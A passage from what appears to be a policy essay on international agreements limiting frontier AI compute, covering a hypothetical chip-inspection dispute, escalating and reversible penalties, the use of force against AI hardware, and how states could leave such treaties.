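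**Query (day 10).** A raises the matter in the commission. It gives its estimate of the heat but withholds the images so that B can't learn how sharp they are.

**Explanation (day 15).** B replies that the new hall holds a bank's ordinary servers. B would say the same if it were cheating, so A needs evidence it can check. B supplies the bank's lease and the site's electricity readings, but no delivery records. The readings confirm A's estimate of how much power the site used, but not what used it.

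**Visit (day 18).** B lets four inspectors in. It covers the bank's screens but allows them to count the machines. They find 10,000 undeclared AI chips, all running since the hall opened. The site's operator says it installed them for the bank and forgot to register them. Its logs for six of the 18 days are missing.

**Finding (day 25).** The panel reports that 30,000 chips could have made at most 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations in the 18 days before the visit at 40% utilisation, or about 2.8 × 10²⁵ at 60%. It finds that B broke its duty to declare the chips, but that this site can't have broken the training limit by itself. It can't rule out a training run shared with other sites. It doesn't say whether B's government knew, because the evidence is inconclusive.

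**Response (day 32).** In the commission, B agrees to register the chips and keep them off until inspectors have recovered the missing logs. It also lets inspectors into three other sites belonging to the same operator. A holds back a shipment of chips until B has done all this.

The case took a third of the 96 days. It would have gone differently if B had refused the visit. Suppose A had thought there was a 30% chance that B was cheating, and that a cheating government would refuse 80% of the time, while an honest one would refuse 20% of the time to protect its secrets. After a refusal, A should raise its estimate to 63%. That is high enough to justify stopping chip shipments, but it is a poor basis for bombing a data centre.

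### Penalties that can be lifted

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that proposals for an AI agency need to specify what would trigger closer scrutiny and how responses would escalate. The mildest response is to suspend a benefit, such as shared safety research. Chip restrictions hurt the offender more. The next step is reciprocal withdrawal, in which the injured side stops observing the limit the other broke.

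Starting with mild responses makes sense because the evidence will sometimes be wrong. If monitoring has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each year, and any alarm ends the agreement for good, the agreement has about a 40% chance of ending by mistake within ten years.

Temporary penalties can still deter. In the arming game, a state that cheats for one round gains 1, and each round of mutual arming afterwards costs it 2. If the other side catches it with probability q and then arms for L rounds before returning to restraint, cheating doesn't pay as long as

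2q(d + d² + … + dᴸ) ≥ 1.

For a government with a discount factor d of 0.9, one round of punishment is enough if detection is certain, because 2 × 0.9 is 1.8. If the chance of detection is 50%, one round gives 0.9, which is slightly too little, so two rounds are needed, which give 1.71.

This reasoning fails if cheating might give one side a permanent lead. It also assumes that the two sides can go back to where they were. They can switch off undeclared chips, but they can't reliably delete a model that somebody has copied. If B had finished a forbidden model, A might insist on training one of the same size, which would restore the balance but leave the world with two models of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent.

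### When the penalty is force

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further, allowing "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and the attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions.

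The paper argues that states would use force anyway if they believed superintelligence threatened everyone's survival, so it is better to write down when they may use it and when they must stop. It cites the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

None of those targets had nuclear weapons. The bombings also damaged the inspections they were meant to support. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 attack and did not return for almost four years, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the 2025 strikes.

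Between the United States and China, a promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe. The threat of attack could also undermine the rest of the agreement. The draft requires governments to gather their chips in declared facilities, partly because these are easier to disable. A government that feared an attack would have a reason to hide some chips elsewhere, and its rival would take the hidden chips as proof of cheating. As in the game of distrust, both might prefer peace and still end up fighting. The draft's rules could restrain a strong state that was about to attack a weak one. But for a dispute between nuclear powers, an agreement would be safer if its penalties were limited to chip restrictions, trade restrictions and reciprocal withdrawal, even though these might fail against a government determined to violate it.

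### Leaving the agreement

Published proposals disagree about how easily a state should be able to leave.

| Proposal | Notice | What the leaving state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 6 months | Decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 12 months | The same, and also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
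| Finke (2026) | 4 months | Point to extraordinary events |

The oldest of the three, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose. Its disputes clause doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, worries that a country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to catch up. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country finished building, so the notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. Scher and colleagues are concerned instead with a state that leaves the agreement. Under their draft, it would give up the means to build dangerous AI before leaving and could still be attacked afterwards. They acknowledge finding little precedent for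 such terms.

The proposed clause would protect the countries that stay, but it defeats much of the purpose of an exit clause. If a country would lose all its large clusters by leaving, a government that has lost faith in the agreement may prefer to stay and hide a few. Many governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

Finke assumes that great powers would keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. An alternative is for each party to hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a rival's work by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention a similar idea, a switch that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave it out of their draft. Such a switch would make a strike on a data centre unnecessary. It would also let each government shut down hospitals, banks and offices in the other country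 that depended on those clusters, perhaps in a quarrel unrelated to AI.
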